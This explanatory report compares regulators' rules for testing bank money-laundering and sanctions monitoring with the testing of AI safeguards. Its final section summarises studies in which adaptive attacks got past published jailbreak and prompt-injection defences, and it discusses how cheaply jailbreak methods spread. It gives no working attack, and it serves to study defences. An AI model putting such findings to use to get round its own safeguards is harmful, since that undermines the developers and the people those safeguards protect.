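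In its June 2026 draft guidelines, the EU's Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) told firms to stress-test their monitoring regularly and validate it after material changes, according to the law firm CMS's summary, *AMLA publishes draft guidelines on ongoing monitoring under Article 26(5) AMLR*. AMLA also stated that owning advanced technology does not prove that monitoring works. Under the draft, firms could close alerts automatically only when automated analysis found nothing suspicious, which offers little protection if that analysis fails.

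AMLA published its final guidelines on 2 December 2026. *AMLA wants firms to notice when ownership changes* (Abbott Pugh, 2026) highlights their emphasis on knowing who owns a customer. This suggests testing a case that name-matching tests omit, in which a sanctioned person buys a company that is already a customer. Paperjam's *Risque anti-blanchiment*, a report from Luxembourg, adds that firms will have to show how their controls actually reduce risk.

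American guidance has become looser. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on testing models, along with a 2021 statement on models used against money laundering. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It is not enforceable, but a bank can still face action for unsafe practices. It mentions out-of-time testing and recommends comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes, but banks mostly don't know the real outcomes of cases they cleared.

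| | New York's Part 504 | EU regulation | US model guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding | Binding from July 2027 | Not enforceable |
| Testing | End to end, before and after introduction | Independent test of controls | Before first use, then continued monitoring |
| Evasion | Not in its list of tests | Part of the risk assessment | Not among its reasons for monitoring |
| Simple rules | Covered | Covered | Excluded |
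| Generative AI | Covered if part of the system | Covered if part of the controls | Excluded |

The last two rows matter for the detectors that banks use. Neither a fixed rule that flags transactions above $10,000 nor a language model that dismisses sanctions alerts meets the American definition of a model. The guidance leaves banks to choose suitable controls for both. The rules may change again, since the Federal Register (2026) carried a proposal for new anti-money-laundering programme rules in the same month.

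None of Part 504, the American guidance and the EU regulation's articles on controls and monitoring sets a maximum miss rate, asks for recall by case type or requires testers who adapt. British enforcement comes closer to judging results. OFSI's *Sanctions compliance in practice* (2026) stresses that the regulator looks at how effectively controls operate, as well as whether they exist. Law360's *Citi Fine Warns Firms To Stress-Test Sanctions Controls* quotes lawyers who drew the lesson in its title from the fine.

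If every bank had to report its results for the type of case it handles worst, banks would still choose which types to test, and a bank that tested only easy ones would report the best figure. A regulator could avoid this by writing the cases itself, as the FCA did when it planted names in British firms' screening systems, and by keeping some of them secret.

### AI systems outside finance

Developers of language models face a similar problem, because some users try to make the models produce dangerous material or ignore their instructions. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got past 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time, although most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan and colleagues (2025) got past each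 of the eight defences they tested more than half the time.

These drops are large and consistent with the results for fraud detectors. They were measured on particular defences at one point in time, so they don't give a failure rate for the systems companies run today. But they show that a good score on a fixed test is weak evidence that a defence will work against people trying to get past it.

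Some testers already report how much effort it takes to get past a system. Britain's AI Security Institute found in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that its experts needed about 40 times as long to defeat one model's safeguards against biological misuse as to defeat those of another model released six months earlier.

The comparison with banks fails in several ways, most importantly because an attempt on a chatbot can cost far less. If an attempt at a bank costs £200 in documents and accounts, a miss rate of 0.1% makes a success cost £200,000 on average. If an attempt on a chatbot costs a penny, the same miss rate makes a success cost £10. A recall high enough to ruin a launderer might therefore barely slow down someone using a script to attack a chatbot.

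Ways past a chatbot's safeguards also spread more easily than ways past a bank's controls. A launderer who finds a weak bank still needs an account there, and the bank may later trace and freeze the money. Someone who gets past a chatbot's safeguards can post the method online for others to copy, and the developer can't take back information the model has already given out. Where one success can do serious harm, the share of attempts that fail is the wrong thing to report. With a miss rate of 0.1%, a developer should expect ten successes in 10,000 attempts.

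Developers that keep records of their models' answers have a much better chance than banks of finding past misses. They can read an answer and often tell whether it contains something the safeguards should have blocked, whereas a laundered payment looks like any other.

Developers can also make their position more like a bank's by checking users' identities, limiting attempts and closing the accounts of people who keep trying. Each of these steps makes attacks harder, but testing with a fixed set of prompts would not measure that improvement. The steps also burden honest users, and they don't work for models whose weights anyone can download, because an attacker can run such a model privately and try as often as they like.
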